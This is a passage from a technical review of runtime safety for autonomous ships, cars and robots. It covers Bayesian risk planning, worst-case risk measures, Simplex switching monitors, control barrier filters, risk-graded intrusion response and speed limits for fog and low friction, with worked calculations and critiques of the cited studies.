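The experiment shows that the planner is fast enough but not that its routes are safer, which would require comparing accidents or near misses with those of an ordinary planner. Gezer and colleagues also chose the network's weights and variances themselves and suggest that a structured survey of experts might change them. The network does not represent uncertainty about those choices, so a probability based on a guess looks the same as one based on solid knowledge.

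The planner also assumes that other vessels keep their course and speed until the next plan. This assumption makes time to collision unreliable, and a Bayesian network that uses the distance of closest approach as an input still depends on it. Replanning every few seconds limits how long the planner relies on a wrong prediction, but it cannot predict a turn before it begins. SINADRA's prediction of intentions would be a natural addition, and Utne and colleagues had already included such a prediction for obstacles in their 2020 network.

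The omission is most serious in a head-on encounter, because the planner does not account for the international collision regulations, which require both vessels to turn to starboard and pass on each other's port side. If the planner calculates slightly less risk to port, it may turn that way, assuming the other vessel will go straight on. But a captain who follows the rules will turn to starboard, towards the same side. Gezer and colleagues recognise that a manoeuvre other vessels do not expect adds risk even when the planned distance is large, and propose including the regulations in the network.

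### Averages and worst cases

The risk index is an average, so a fairly likely serious accident and an unlikely disaster can have the same index. Suppose route A has a 16% chance of critical consequences and route B has a 4% chance of catastrophic ones. Both have an average weight of 10.24 and an index of 0.04, so the planner treats them as equally risky.

Conditional value at risk looks only at the bad end of the distribution. At the 95% level, it is the average of the worst 5% of outcomes:

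CVaR₉₅ = (1/0.05) ∫ VaRᵤ du, from u = 0.95 to 1

VaRᵤ, the value at risk, is the smallest weight that the outcome stays at or below with probability u.

| | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| Possible harm | 16% critical | 4% catastrophic |
| Average weight | 10.24 | 10.24 |
| Value at risk, 95% | 64 | 0 |
| Conditional value at risk, 95% | 64 | 204.8 |

On route A, the worst 5% of outcomes are all critical. On route B, they consist of the 4% that are catastrophic and another 1% without harm, so the conditional value at risk is 0.04 × 256/0.05 = 204.8. This measure therefore strongly favours route A. Plain value at risk is a poor choice for a ship because it ignores the 4% chance of catastrophe, which lies beyond the 95% level, and so favours route B.

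The comparison also depends on how many of the worst outcomes engineers average. If they use the worst 20% instead, both routes score 51.2. The routes tie on the overall average partly because Gezer and colleagues made each severity level four times as bad as the one below. With a factor of five, route B would have the higher average. Engineers can therefore express caution about disasters through either steeper severity weights or a measure of the worst cases. Gezer and colleagues chose the overall average because it is simpler to calculate, and they leave the other measures to future work.

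Engineers have to decide what to measure before choosing between averages and worst cases. In *Evaluating the effect of risk metrics for supporting operational decision-making*, Kristensen, Maidana and colleagues (2025) compared three measures for an uncrewed surface vessel that follows an underwater vehicle: expected economic loss, individual risk (the danger to a single person) and the probability of a hazardous event. In simulation and in tests with a real vessel in the Trondheimsfjord, they found that the choice of measure influenced the vessel's planned path.

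An invented example shows how this can happen.

| Route | Probability of an accident | Cost if it happens | Chance that it kills a given person | Expected loss | Individual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past rocks | 1% | €200,000 | 0 | €2,000 | 0 |
| Across a ferry lane | 0.5% | €500,000 | 10% | €2,500 | 0.05% |
| Past fishing nets | 3% | €20,000 | 0.1% | €600 | 0.003% |

The ferry lane has the lowest probability of an accident, the fishing nets the lowest expected loss, and the rocks the lowest individual risk. A planner that minimized the probability of an accident would send the vessel across the ferry lane, the most dangerous choice for people. Kristensen and colleagues therefore advise designers to consider how a risk measure could affect safety before building it into a controller.

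For an uncrewed vessel, it seems sensible to set a hard limit on the danger to people first, then minimise the expected loss among the routes that meet it. A single index can hide the difference between harm to people and other losses. The 2026 planner gives a large oil spill and a death the same weight, although the method allows separate severity nodes for people, the environment and the ship. Gezer and colleagues report that Utne (2025) concluded in *A Systematic Review of Risk Metrics for AI and Autonomous Systems* that the choice of measure remains open.

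### A risk map for the remote operator

Besides finding a route, the search provides the data for a risk map of the area. Every point in the tree stores the network's complete results, including the probabilities of collision and grounding. Software can fill in the gaps between the points and smooth the result into a map with a separate layer for each kind of accident. The map includes points that the planner rejected as too dangerous, so it also covers places the ship will avoid.

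In the case study by Utne and colleagues, the supervisor on shore can change the route or, in an emergency, order the ship to hold its position or circle the nearest waypoint. A risk map could help with that decision. Suppose the ship proposes a long detour. The supervisor sees on the map that a fishing boat has turned the direct route red on the collision layer, while the grounding layer is clear. If the boat's skipper confirms by radio that the boat is about to leave, the supervisor can let the ship wait instead. With only a combined index of 0.16, the supervisor would not know to ask about the boat.

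The map can also mislead, because its values depend on the heading and arrival time of the routes that the search explored. A green patch may not be safe for a ship that arrives later or from another direction, so a supervisor who draws a new route by hand should have the software evaluate it again. Smoothing can make a narrow danger look milder than it was in the search. Nobody has calibrated the network, so colours or ranks would be less misleading than a display that shows "collision: 20%", which would suggest a precision that the number does not have.

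A supervisor also cannot study a new map every 17 seconds, especially when watching several ships. *Development of risk indicators for losing navigational control of autonomous ships* (2022) uses a Bayesian network to identify risk indicators for a particular vessel. The supervisor could use a few of these indicators to decide when to look at the ship, and then use the map to find out what is wrong.

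## When should a simpler, safer controller take over?

A supervisor on shore may have minutes to correct a ship's route, but a car at 50 km/h needs correcting much sooner, so it has to switch to a safer mode of driving automatically. The usual design is the Simplex architecture. A high-performance controller, often a neural network, normally operates the machine. A simpler and usually slower trusted controller, which engineers have analysed well enough to rely on, is ready to take over. A switching monitor, also called the decision module, chooses between them. Engineers have to prove only that the trusted controller and the monitor work, so the high-performance controller can be as complex as they like. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) trace the design to the need to test new controllers on safety-critical machines and update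 their software during operation.

The monitor decides whether to switch based on the recovery region, the set of states from which the trusted controller can still keep the machine safe. A state is the list of numbers describing the machine's situation, such as a car's speed and its distance from the vehicle ahead. Once the machine leaves this region, switching no longer guarantees safety.

### The last moment to switch

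Suppose a car driven by a learned controller approaches a stopped vehicle at 50 km/h on a wet road and does not slow down. The trusted controller brakes at a = 4 m/s². Its stopping distance from speed v is v²/(2a), here 24 metres, so the recovery region is all states where the distance d to the stopped vehicle is at least v²/(2a).

A monitor that switches at exactly 24 metres is too late, because the car keeps moving while the computer measures, decides and applies the brakes. If this takes T seconds, the car travels vT metres before it starts braking and hits the vehicle at a speed of √(2avT). The monitor therefore has to switch while the car is still at least its full stopping distance, vT + v²/2a, from the vehicle.

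The table assumes that the radar first detects the stopped vehicle at 35 metres.

| Delay | Latest safe distance for the switch | Distance left to the learned driver | Impact speed if the switch comes at 24 metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.1 m | 10.9 m | 0 |
| 0.1 s | 25.5 m | 9.5 m | 12 km/h |
| 0.5 s | 31.1 m | 3.9 m | 27 km/h |

If the learned driver might also accelerate at 2 m/s² during a half-second delay, the simpler controller would have to take over almost 35 metres from the stopped vehicle, as soon as that vehicle is detectable. The learned driver would then never handle a stopped vehicle. A slow monitor therefore either reduces safety or removes most of the benefit of using the learned driver.

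*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) argues that checking that the next state is safe is not enough for a machine with inertia. A car travelling at 50 km/h, 10 metres from an obstacle, has not crashed yet, but no controller can brake hard enough to stop it in time.

### Recovery regions worked out in advance

For a car and a stopped vehicle, one formula describes the recovery region. Most machines need a numerical approximation. Nesti and colleagues built one for a pole balanced on the end of a rotating arm. The state x has four numbers, the two angles and how fast they change. The approximate region is an ellipsoid, all states with

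xᵀPx < 1

where P is a matrix that makes the ellipsoid as large as possible while it still fits inside the true region. The value of xᵀPx works as an instability index, with 0 for a balanced pole and 1 for the boundary. Computing it takes less than half a microsecond. When somebody pushed the pole hard, the neural network drove it towards instability, and the monitor switched in time for the trusted controller to recover it.

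The ellipsoid only roughly fits the true region, so the monitor intervenes in many states from which the trusted controller could still have recovered. The monitor should evaluate the predicted next state, because one bad command can carry the pole across the boundary before the next check. Nesti and colleagues left out the prediction to save computing time, and in this experiment the extra margin from the rough fit made up for the omission. They sampled the ellipsoid's boundary while varying the model's parameters by 5% and found no unrecoverable state, which is reassuring but, as they acknowledge, not an absolute guarantee.

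Another approach is to simulate many starting states and keep those from which the trusted controller recovers. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, did this for a delivery robot that must stay within a metre of its path. They combined 11,907 starting states with 100 random paths, about 1.2 million simulations. In the region they accepted, the robot never strayed more than 0.681 metres. It can move 5 centimetres in one control period, so they subtracted that distance and set the limit at 0.631 metres.

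The robot was then tested on a track with sharp corners, using a learned controller whose training had deliberately been cut short. On its own, this controller let the robot stray 2.75 metres from the path. With Simplex, the largest deviation was 0.94 metres, which meets the requirement but is well above the worst case in the simulations, 0.681 metres. The random paths in the simulations had not included such sharp corners.

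On the same track, the fully trained controller averaged 0.73 m/s but strayed by up to 1.38 metres. With Simplex, it averaged 0.492 m/s and strayed by up to 0.71 metres. The trusted controller alone averaged 0.490 m/s and strayed by up to 0.54 metres, so using it all the time on this track would have sacrificed almost no speed compared with Simplex. On a gently curving track, Simplex was 9% faster than the trusted controller and just as accurate.

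### Calculating reachable states during operation

Reachability analysis calculates the set of states the machine could reach in the next few moments, given the uncertainties. The monitor switches to the simpler controller if this set touches a hazard or extends beyond the recovery region. Suppose a car is between 39 and 41 metres from a stopped vehicle and its speed is between 13.5 and 14.3 m/s. If it holds its speed for half a second, the distance will be between 31.9 and 34.2 metres. Even the worst combination, 31.9 metres at 14.3 m/s, leaves more than the 25.6 metres needed to stop, so the learned driver can continue.

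This calculation covers only the present situation, whereas a region computed in advance has to hold for every situation where the machine might use it. The drawback is computing time. The exact set soon becomes complicated, so software encloses it in a simpler shape, and the excess grows with every step. If the motion turns a square by 45 degrees and the software draws an upright square around the result, the sides grow by a factor of √2. After ten such steps, they are 32 times too long. Researchers call this the wrapping effect. Shapes that fit more closely reduce it but take longer to compute. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, judge the precise methods for nonlinear motion too demanding for most on-board computers. If the calculation misses its deadline, the monitor has no result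 for the proposed command.

Calculating the states a system can reach can be fast when its motion is simple. Mehmood and colleagues did this for seven robots, whose combined state was described by 28 numbers, in about 2 milliseconds on a laptop. The robots' motion followed linear equations, which make the calculation much easier.

### Checking a backup plan at every step

Black-box Simplex, the design by Mehmood and colleagues, needs neither a recovery region nor a proof about the backup controller. At each step:

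1. The high-performance controller proposes its next command.
2. The backup controller adds further commands that should bring the machine to safety, such as braking to a halt.
3. The decision module simulates the whole plan. It accepts the plan only if the machine stays safe throughout, and would stay safe for ever by repeating the last command.
4. If the plan passes, the module stores it and carries out the first command. If the plan fails or the check takes too long, the module carries out the next command of the plan it already holds.

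Suppose the car makes such a decision every tenth of a second. At 26.4 metres from the stopped vehicle, the plan "hold speed for one step, then brake" needs 25.5 metres, so the module accepts it. One step later the car is 25.0 metres away. The new plan also needs 25.5 metres, so the module rejects it. It returns to the stored plan, whose next command is to brake, and the car stops with 0.9 metres to spare.

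The safety proof is by induction. The machine starts with a permanently safe plan, such as standing still. At each step, the decision module either replaces the current plan with another permanently safe one or carries out the plan's next command. The rest of a permanently safe plan is also permanently safe, so the machine always has a permanently safe plan. The proof assumes nothing about either controller, only that the decision module never accepts a plan that isn't permanently safe.

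This proof would also hold for a module that rejected every plan. Mehmood and colleagues therefore also prove that the high-performance controller keeps full control if all its commands are recoverable, the backup controller finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the module accepts every safe plan. A poor backup controller thus reduces performance but not safety.

In the first case study by Mehmood and colleagues, simulated robots started on a circle and crossed to the opposite side. The researchers made both controllers unreliable by cutting short the optimisation that produces their commands. With twelve robots, the module rejected ten plans and used stored ones instead. All the robots arrived, and no two came closer than 1.724 units, just above the collision threshold of 1.7.

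The second case study uses simulated F-16 aircraft that fly towards the centre of a circle. The backup controller consists of neural networks compressed from ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Most analyses of ACAS Xu have covered only two aircraft at a time. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so a plan must end with all aircraft flying nearly level and moving apart for several seconds. The module required a separation of 457 metres (1,500 feet).

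| Aircraft | Smallest separation, networks alone | Smallest separation, black-box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 53 m | 488 m |
| 4 | 1,628 m | 488 m |
| 15 | Collision | 457 m |

With three and fifteen aircraft, Simplex prevented safety violations that the networks would otherwise have caused. With four, the networks were already safe but forced long detours, and Simplex let the aircraft fly much closer to their intended lines. The fifteen aircraft settled into a roundabout pattern that nobody had programmed.

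The simulated aircraft kept the required separation with only 15 centimetres to spare. That is enough in a simulation where the module's model matches the aircraft exactly, but real aircraft would need a margin for position errors and wind. Computing time is also a concern. The laptop simulated one aircraft 55 times faster than real time, so if it simulated fifteen one after another, it would cover only about seven seconds of flight for each in the two seconds between decisions.

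### Recovery regions that depend on context

The October 2026 work by Jäger and colleagues seeks a compromise between a cautious region computed in advance and an expensive calculation on board. How well their delivery robot recovers depends on the curvature of its path. They divide the possible curvatures into narrow ranges and use reachability analysis before deployment to find a recovery region Aₖ for each range k. This took about 100 minutes on a laptop for each trusted controller. During operation, the robot looks up the ranges that occur on the path ahead and intersects their regions:

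A = ⋂ Aₖ, over the ranges k that occur ahead

On a straight stretch, the robot can ignore states that would be unrecoverable only in a tight left-hand bend. Intersecting fewer recoverable regions leaves a region at least as large, so the learned controller can keep control for longer. Deciding whether to switch controllers takes 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.1 milliseconds at worst, within a 50-millisecond control period.

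The robot also has two trusted controllers. One is slower and can recover from more states, and the other returns to the path faster. A command is acceptable if either controller could recover from its result. In simulation, with faults that reversed the steering, using both let the robot stray 0.44 metres on average before the switch, a small gain over the 0.41 and 0.39 metres for the individual controllers. The robot stayed within its one-metre limit in all 4,000 runs.

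The proof did not hold on the physical robot, whose wheel slip and motor response time the model ignores. Predicting one control period ahead had been enough in simulation, but the physical robot strayed up to 11 metres. Predicting ten periods ahead kept each trusted controller within the limit, but the robot still exceeded it three times when it could switch between them. Only predicting fifteen periods, or 0.75 seconds, ahead kept every test within a metre, and the largest deviation was 0.68 metres. Jäger and colleagues found these horizons by trial, so the proof does not cover the margin that kept the real robot safe. They then let a neural network drive on an urban test track with a horizon of twelve periods. In three runs it stayed within 0.42 metres of the path and needed about one short intervention per run.

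### Changing the command instead of the controller

A safety filter leaves the high-performance controller in charge and changes its command as little as possible. Engineers define a function h that is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary, called a control barrier function. At every step the filter picks the command closest to the proposed one that satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −kh

where k is a positive constant. The closer the machine is to the boundary, the more slowly it may approach it. For a robot that drives at speed u towards a wall at distance d, with h = d, the condition becomes u ≤ kd. With k = 0.5 per second, the robot may drive at 2 m/s when it is 4 metres away but only at 0.5 m/s when it is 1 metre away.

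Jäger and colleagues list several weaknesses of such filters. Finding a valid h for a machine with limited brakes and steering is difficult. Near the boundary, small fluctuations can turn the filter on and off rapidly, which wears out the motors. Two constraints can also conflict. If a vehicle has stopped ahead and a lorry is close behind, perhaps no command satisfies both.

Blending mixes the commands of the two controllers to avoid an abrupt change. Ramakrishna, Harstell and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems*, tested it on a small remote-controlled car that follows a track. A neural network and a conventional lane-detection program each compute a steering command, θ_L and θ_C, and the car uses

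θ = W_L θ_L + W_C θ_C

with weights that add up to 1. Reinforcement learning chose the weights and the speed, with a reward for driving fast near the centre of the track. The network received a weight of 0.95 on straight stretches and 0.80 in curves.

In ten laps at 0.65 m/s, the blended controller left the track three times. At the same speed, the network alone left it eight times in the curves, and the lane-detection program left it ten times. The software had learned its weights on this same track, so the counts may overstate how well the method works. Running both controllers raised the computing time per command from about 80 to 130 milliseconds.

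Neither controller is trustworthy, so this method is not Simplex in the strict sense. Above 0.35 m/s, the vehicle left the track more often under the lane-detection program than under the network. Ramakrishna and colleagues therefore recommend the method only for systems that can tolerate occasional violations.

A simple counterexample shows the danger of blending. An obstacle stands in the middle of the road. The network steers 20 degrees left and the trusted controller 20 degrees right, and both would pass it safely. With equal weights, the car steers

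0.5 × (−20°) + 0.5 × 20° = 0°

and drives straight into the obstacle. Blending is safe only if every command between the two is safe. Even braking does not always qualify. If the car can stop in time only by braking as hard as possible, any weight on a gentler command causes a collision. The experiment did not test the problem, because the two controllers never steered fully in opposite directions on these tracks.

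### Letting a risk estimate decide

A fixed boundary treats all states on the same side alike. If the monitor has an estimated collision rate for each controller in the present situation, it can compare them and switch when

λ_H − λ_T > m

Here λ_H is the rate with the high-performance controller, λ_T is the rate with the trusted controller, and m is the extra risk that the better performance justifies.

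| Invented situation | λ_H, per minute | λ_T, per minute | Decision with m = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| City street, dry | 0.005 | 0.004 | Keep the learned driver |
| City street, rain | 0.06 | 0.02 | Switch |
| Fast road, one camera blurred | 0.01 | 0.03 | Keep the learned driver |

The bow-tie estimate could supply such rates if engineers drew a diagram for each controller. On the fast road, the slow trusted controller risks a collision from behind, so always switching to it when a camera blurs would be more dangerous. An estimated rate does not prove that a controller is safe, so it is sensible to keep the recovery region as a hard limit and use the risk estimate only inside it.

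The trusted controller can also intervene in stages. Nesti and colleagues put a rover with a top speed of about 3 m/s in a corridor and defined three zones by the distance to the nearest obstacle. The trusted controller limited the speed to 1.5 m/s in the outermost zone and 1 m/s in the next, and stopped the rover in the innermost. When they threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, it triggered a stop within a tenth of a second. In a simulated attack that doubled the network's speed commands, the zones slowed the rover in the bends and it finished the course without a stop. They validated the zones at top speed only for obstacles in front, because the corridor was two metres wide and side zones large enough for that speed would have caused constant false stops.

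RAIL, a framework by Wasif, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles*, grades its response by a risk score. The score combines three warning signs, each between 0 and 1:

- the difference between the planned and the actual curvature of the car's path, with weight 0.3;
- a short time to collision, with weight 0.4;
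- lidar readings unlike those in normal driving, with weight 0.3.

The formula is

S = 1 − ∏ᵢ (1 − wᵢrᵢ)

where rᵢ is the value of a sign and wᵢ its weight. With values of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.1, the score is 1 − 0.94 × 0.64 × 0.97 ≈ 0.42. Above a threshold of 0.3, RAIL selects a protective action, such as extra braking, a speed cap or a limit on steering, and blends it with the learned command. The protective action gets more weight as the score rises. The software learns from experience which action suits which combination of signs.

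Wasif and colleagues intend one strong sign to trigger a response, but the published weights do not achieve this. If the lidar sign is 1, its maximum, and the others are 0, the score is exactly 0.3, which does not exceed the threshold. The time-to-collision sign has to exceed 0.75 to trigger a response on its own.

RAIL showed an advantage under attack, but in ordinary simulated driving it performed about the same as the best comparable method, HAIM-DRL. Both reached their destination without an accident in 85% of ordinary runs. RAIL had 0.75 safety violations per run, compared with 0.76 for HAIM-DRL and 0.03 for a human expert.

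| Attack | Method | Successful runs | Human had to take over | Attacks that caused a crash or road departure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False steering and acceleration commands | HAIM-DRL | 62% | 74% | 65% |
| False steering and acceleration commands | RAIL | 68% | 37% | 34% |
| Phantom obstacle in the lidar data | HAIM-DRL | 77% | 17% | 20% |
| Phantom obstacle in the lidar data | RAIL | 80% | 3% | 11% |

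The safety layer could correct the false commands because they entered the system before it. An attacker with access to the wires between the safety layer and the motors would bypass it. Removing the time-to-collision sign cut the success rate in ordinary driving from 85% to 67%, while removing the lidar sign cut it only to 83%. Wasif and colleagues report success in 41% of runs in a second simulator, CARLA, with slightly more violations than HAIM-DRL. RAIL's blending is less prone to the cancellation problem than an average of two complete controllers, because a speed cap or extra braking never steers the car the other way. However, a steering limit could still weaken a necessary swerve.

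### Handing control back

If the monitor takes and returns control at the same limit, the machine may switch back and forth several times a second. For example, if the limit is a risk difference of 0.03 a minute and the estimate fluctuates between 0.028 and 0.032, each fluctuation causes a switch. With hysteresis, which means separate limits for taking and returning control, the monitor might take control above 0.03 and return it only below 0.01.

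The pendulum's trusted controller takes over when the instability index reaches 1 and hands back control when the index falls below 0.1. An alternative is to wait a minimum time before handing back control. In 2025, Jäger and colleagues set this wait to 12.45 seconds, the longest recovery in their simulations, which kept the robot in its slow mode long after most recoveries were complete. In 2026, they instead returned the robot to the learned controller once it entered a small region around the path where the trusted controller is provably stable. With this change, the longest intervention on the urban track lasted 1.05 seconds.

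These rules check whether the machine has recovered, but not whether the learned controller has. A network that fails because of mud on the camera will fail again as soon as it regains control, so the car will still alternate between straying and recovering, though more slowly. The monitor should also require that the cause of the failure is gone, for example that the camera image is clear. After a stop in the rover's innermost zone, a human operator must confirm before the network may drive again.

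### Commands that are safe but ruin the mission

A car can avoid any risk of collision and still skip a delivery, enter a closed area or run out of fuel. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, from June 2026, extends the monitor to cover such failures. Before the car carries out a high-level command, the monitor predicts several steps ahead and checks the distance to other vehicles, the time to collision and the road edge. It also checks whether the car can still reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and finish within its budget. If any predicted step fails a check, a fallback controller keeps the car in its lane and slows it down.

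Each method was tested in 108 simulated runs with injected faulty commands. An ordinary Simplex monitor detected none of the mission failures, and the car completed its mission in 44% of runs, the same as without any monitor. The mission-level monitor raised this to 73% and cut the share of runs in which the car entered a restricted area from 31% to 15%. In 36 runs where a learned controller issued the commands, the mission-level monitor raised the success rate from 28% to 75%.

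Predicting four steps ahead instead of one raised the success rate from 52% to 72%, but predicting eight steps ahead raised it only to 73%. One-step prediction also triggered the fallback about three times as often as four-step prediction, because it detected problems too late to do much about them.

The fallback activated in all 30 runs where the mission failed. In 24 of them the car also violated a driving safety limit, and 21 took place in dense traffic. The fallback slows the car in its lane, which does not help it reach a checkpoint it has missed. The monitor had usually detected the problem, so a fallback that can plan a new route would probably help more than better detection.

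### What the guarantees rest on

Every proof of this kind assumes that the monitor receives the correct state. In the braking example with a delay of 0.1 seconds, the monitor switches at 25.5 metres. If the radar overestimates the distance by 5 metres, the monitor switches when the vehicle is actually 20.5 metres away, and the car hits it at 23 km/h. Engineers can add a margin for errors of known size, but the monitor then intervenes earlier.

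The physical model also has to be adequate. If the road is icy and the car can brake at only 1 m/s², switching controllers at 25.5 metres leads to a collision at 43 km/h. Engineers can lower the speed limit in rain and snow, provided the car recognises the conditions. The model's error can be large even on dry ground, as it was for the delivery robot.

The backup must also be safe in the current situation. Braking to a halt is a good plan on an empty street but a bad one in the fast lane of a motorway, and a stopped car may still need remote help to continue. The main advantage of Black-box Simplex is that it checks each plan in the current situation, but it can only choose among the plans that the backup controller generates.

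Finally, the monitor has to keep running when the learned software crashes or responds late. Nesti and colleagues run the monitor and the learned software in separate virtual machines on the same chip, and the trusted controller takes over if the network's output is late. On the pendulum, the slowest exchange took 3.98 of the 4 milliseconds available, leaving almost no margin.

A perception fault can prevent the switch even if everything else works. Suppose the shared perception software misses the stopped vehicle. The monitor then receives the distance to the next object, perhaps 100 metres away, and the car appears to be well inside its recovery region. Black-box Simplex simulates an empty road and approves every plan. Even if the monitor switched for some other reason, the trusted controller would not brake for the stopped vehicle. An extra margin of 5 metres does not help, because the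 car has no measured distance to that vehicle.

The monitor and the trusted controller need information that does not depend on the learned perception. Nesti and colleagues let both use only lidar, whose readings can be interpreted without a neural network. In their rover, however, the network steers by the same three lidar distances and uses the camera only to recognise a marker at the end of the corridor. A dirty lidar could therefore give all three wrong distances at once.

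Detectors for unfamiliar or degraded images can trigger the switch before the distance readings look dangerous, though Nesti and colleagues leave this to future work. Switching early would help only if the trusted controller can drive without the failed sensor. A car whose cameras and radar are both covered in slush has no better controller to switch to, so it would have to slow down while its last reliable measurements still apply.

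## How does the system adapt to bad weather?

Bad weather shortens the distance at which a car's sensors detect things. It also reduces the tyres' grip, so the car needs more road to stop.

Fog is the easiest case to calculate. Meteorologists define visibility V as the distance over which the air removes 95% of a light beam, so the share left after x metres is about

e^(−3x/V)

Fog weakens a lidar signal more than it weakens the light a camera receives from another car's lamps, because the lidar pulse has to cross the fog twice. When visibility is 100 metres, a vehicle 50 metres away returns 5% of the lidar light it would in clear air, and one 100 metres away returns 0.25%. Car radar uses waves about 4 millimetres long, which pass through fog almost unweakened but lose strength in heavy rain. Snow hides lane markings, and its flakes cause false lidar returns. Herd and colleagues showed that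 object detectors also find fewer people in rain and fog.

A car can brake at no more than μg, where μ is the friction coefficient, a measure of grip, and g is 9.81 m/s². According to *VLM-CASE* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a snow-covered road offers at most half the friction of a dry one. The paper's simulations set μ to 0.8 for dry asphalt, 0.4 for wet asphalt and 0.2 for snow.

### How fast the car may go

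With μg as the deceleration and τ as the delay before braking, the stopping-distance formula becomes

d = vτ + v²/(2μg)

At 20 m/s (72 km/h) and a delay of half a second, the car needs about 39 metres if μ is 0.7 and 78 metres if it is 0.3. Suppose that rain has also cut the distance at which the car detects a stopped vehicle to 50 metres. If it keeps going at 20 m/s with μ at 0.3, it will hit that vehicle at 46 km/h. Setting d equal to the detection range R and solving for v gives the highest speed at which it can still stop in time:

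v = −μgτ + √((μgτ)² + 2μgR)

| Detection range | Friction 0.7 | Friction 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 33.8 m/s (122 km/h) | 22.8 m/s (82 km/h) |
| 50 m | 23.0 m/s (83 km/h) | 15.7 m/s (57 km/h) |

Halving the range reduces the safe speed about as much as the loss of grip does, and the two effects multiply. Without the delay, the formula would reduce to √(2μgR), which depends only on the product of friction and range. A system that corrects for only friction or only range will drive much too fast in a storm that affects both.

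### Measuring range and grip on the move

Neither R nor μ comes with a sensor of its own, so the software has to estimate them. For R, it can record how far away other vehicles are when they first appear in its tracking data. On an empty road it can use fixed objects instead. If the map shows a wall at distance D, and the lidar light from that wall has dropped from its usual strength I₀ to I, the visibility is

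V = 6D / ln(I₀/I)

For a wall 40 metres away that returns 9% of the usual light, this calculation gives a range of 100 metres. A dirty lens or a wet wall also weakens the signal, so either can have the same effect on the result as fog. That error is on the safe side, but the car should be able to detect when its lens needs cleaning. General detectors of unfamiliar images can also flag a downpour, but they do not give a range in metres.

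Grip is harder to measure because a tyre's limit can be detected only when the tyre is close to it. A car that brakes at 1 m/s² without skidding has shown only that μ is at least 0.1. Estimators based on wheel slip, side forces and the car's rotation become accurate once the tyres are generating large forces, but Yang and colleagues point out that they then describe the road already under the car. That is too late for a patch of ice beyond a bend. Cameras can classify the surface further ahead, but this means inferring grip from appearance. Some systems combine both methods.

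### Leaving the domain before it ends

The car can use these estimates to update its operational design domain, the conditions in which it is designed to work. Colwell, Phan and colleagues proposed this in *An Automated Vehicle Safety Concept Based on Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain* (2018). The car stores a description of its domain and restricts it to the conditions its remaining capabilities can handle. With the figures from the table, a car approved for 80 km/h in good conditions would restrict itself to 57 km/h. It could continue through town but would have to leave a motorway where that speed is dangerously slow.

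When a vehicle reaches the border of its operational design domain, the standard ISO 34503 calls for a minimal risk manoeuvre or a handover to a person who is ready to drive. In *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) argue that the domain should include only conditions in which the vehicle can carry out such a manoeuvre. They developed the idea for remotely driven cars, which can lose their radio link, but it applies equally well to weather. A car in fog too thick to find the hard shoulder has no good manoeuvre left. Brettin and colleagues add that stopping without analysing the surroundings does not count as a minimal risk manoeuvre, even if the car ends up somewhere safe.

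The car therefore has to predict when it will leave its domain. Suppose it is travelling at 20 m/s with μ at 0.3, its detection range is 120 metres, and thickening fog is cutting that range by 20 metres a minute. The next exit is 3 kilometres away. At 20 m/s the car needs a range of 78 metres. The fog will cut the range below that after 126 seconds, but the car needs 150 seconds to reach the exit. If it waits until it reaches the limit, it will have to slow down sharply or stop in fog on the open road. If it slows to 15.7 m/s immediately, it needs a range of only 50 metres. The range stays above that for 210 seconds, and the car reaches the exit after 191.

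That plan has a margin of 19 seconds. If the fog reduces the range by 25 metres a minute instead of 20, the range stays sufficient for only 168 seconds and the plan fails, so the software should use a pessimistic rate of change.

### Letting a vision-language model set the limits

VLM-CASE, published in July 2026, tries to give a car some of this foresight. A vision-language model assesses the conditions from the front camera, and its assessment changes the controller's safety limits. In most earlier systems of this type, the model influenced the driving decision while the safety limits stayed fixed.

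1. Every two seconds, the model assigns four labels: the road surface (dry, wet or snow), the weather (clear, heavy rain or dense fog), day or night, and how much artificial light there is.
2. A table converts the surface into a friction value. The other labels each have a score, and their average is the observability o, which is 1 in ideal conditions and close to 0 in the worst.
3. The two numbers define a safety envelope, the set of steering and acceleration commands that the car may use.
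4. Twenty times a second, a conventional controller plans a short stretch of driving within the envelope and carries out the first command.

The controller never waits for the model, which takes 1.18 seconds per image. It uses the latest labels until new ones arrive.

The envelope treats grip as a budget that braking and steering share:

√(a_x² + a_y²) ≤ μg

a_x is the acceleration along the road and a_y is the sideways acceleration in a bend, which is v² divided by the bend's radius. On snow with μ at 0.2, the total acceleration available is 1.96 m/s². A car that takes a bend of 100 metres radius at 50 km/h uses 1.93 m/s² of that for steering, which leaves 0.36 m/s² for braking. At 40 km/h it has 1.52 m/s² left, about four times as much. The controller therefore penalises using too much of the available acceleration in bends ahead, so the car slows down before it reaches them.

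For the following distance, Yang and colleagues start from the worst-case formula of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety and reduce the car's assumed braking to μg. They then add a margin for poor visibility:

(d₀ + kv)(1 − o)^α

where d₀ and k set the size of the margin and α is at most 1. They describe the exponent as keeping the margin small for a moderate loss of visibility, but an exponent below 1 has the opposite effect. With α = 0.5, for example, losing a quarter of the observability already adds half of the full margin. Their results fit the formula better than the description. On a clear, well-lit night with o at 0.83, the average gap was 15 metres longer than by day, and complete darkness added only another 9. For safety this is the better way round.

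### How well it worked

Yang and colleagues tested VLM-CASE in the CARLA simulator against three other controllers: a plain one, one in which a vision-language model adjusts speed and following distance, and one with a safety envelope fixed at dry-road values. In the hardest test, the vehicle ahead braked to a stop. The table shows the share of 18 runs in which the car stayed in its lane and stopped safely.

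| Conditions | Plain controller | Model adjusts driving only | Fixed envelope | VLM-CASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, clear day | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Wet, heavy rain at night | 50% | 78% | 94% | 100% |
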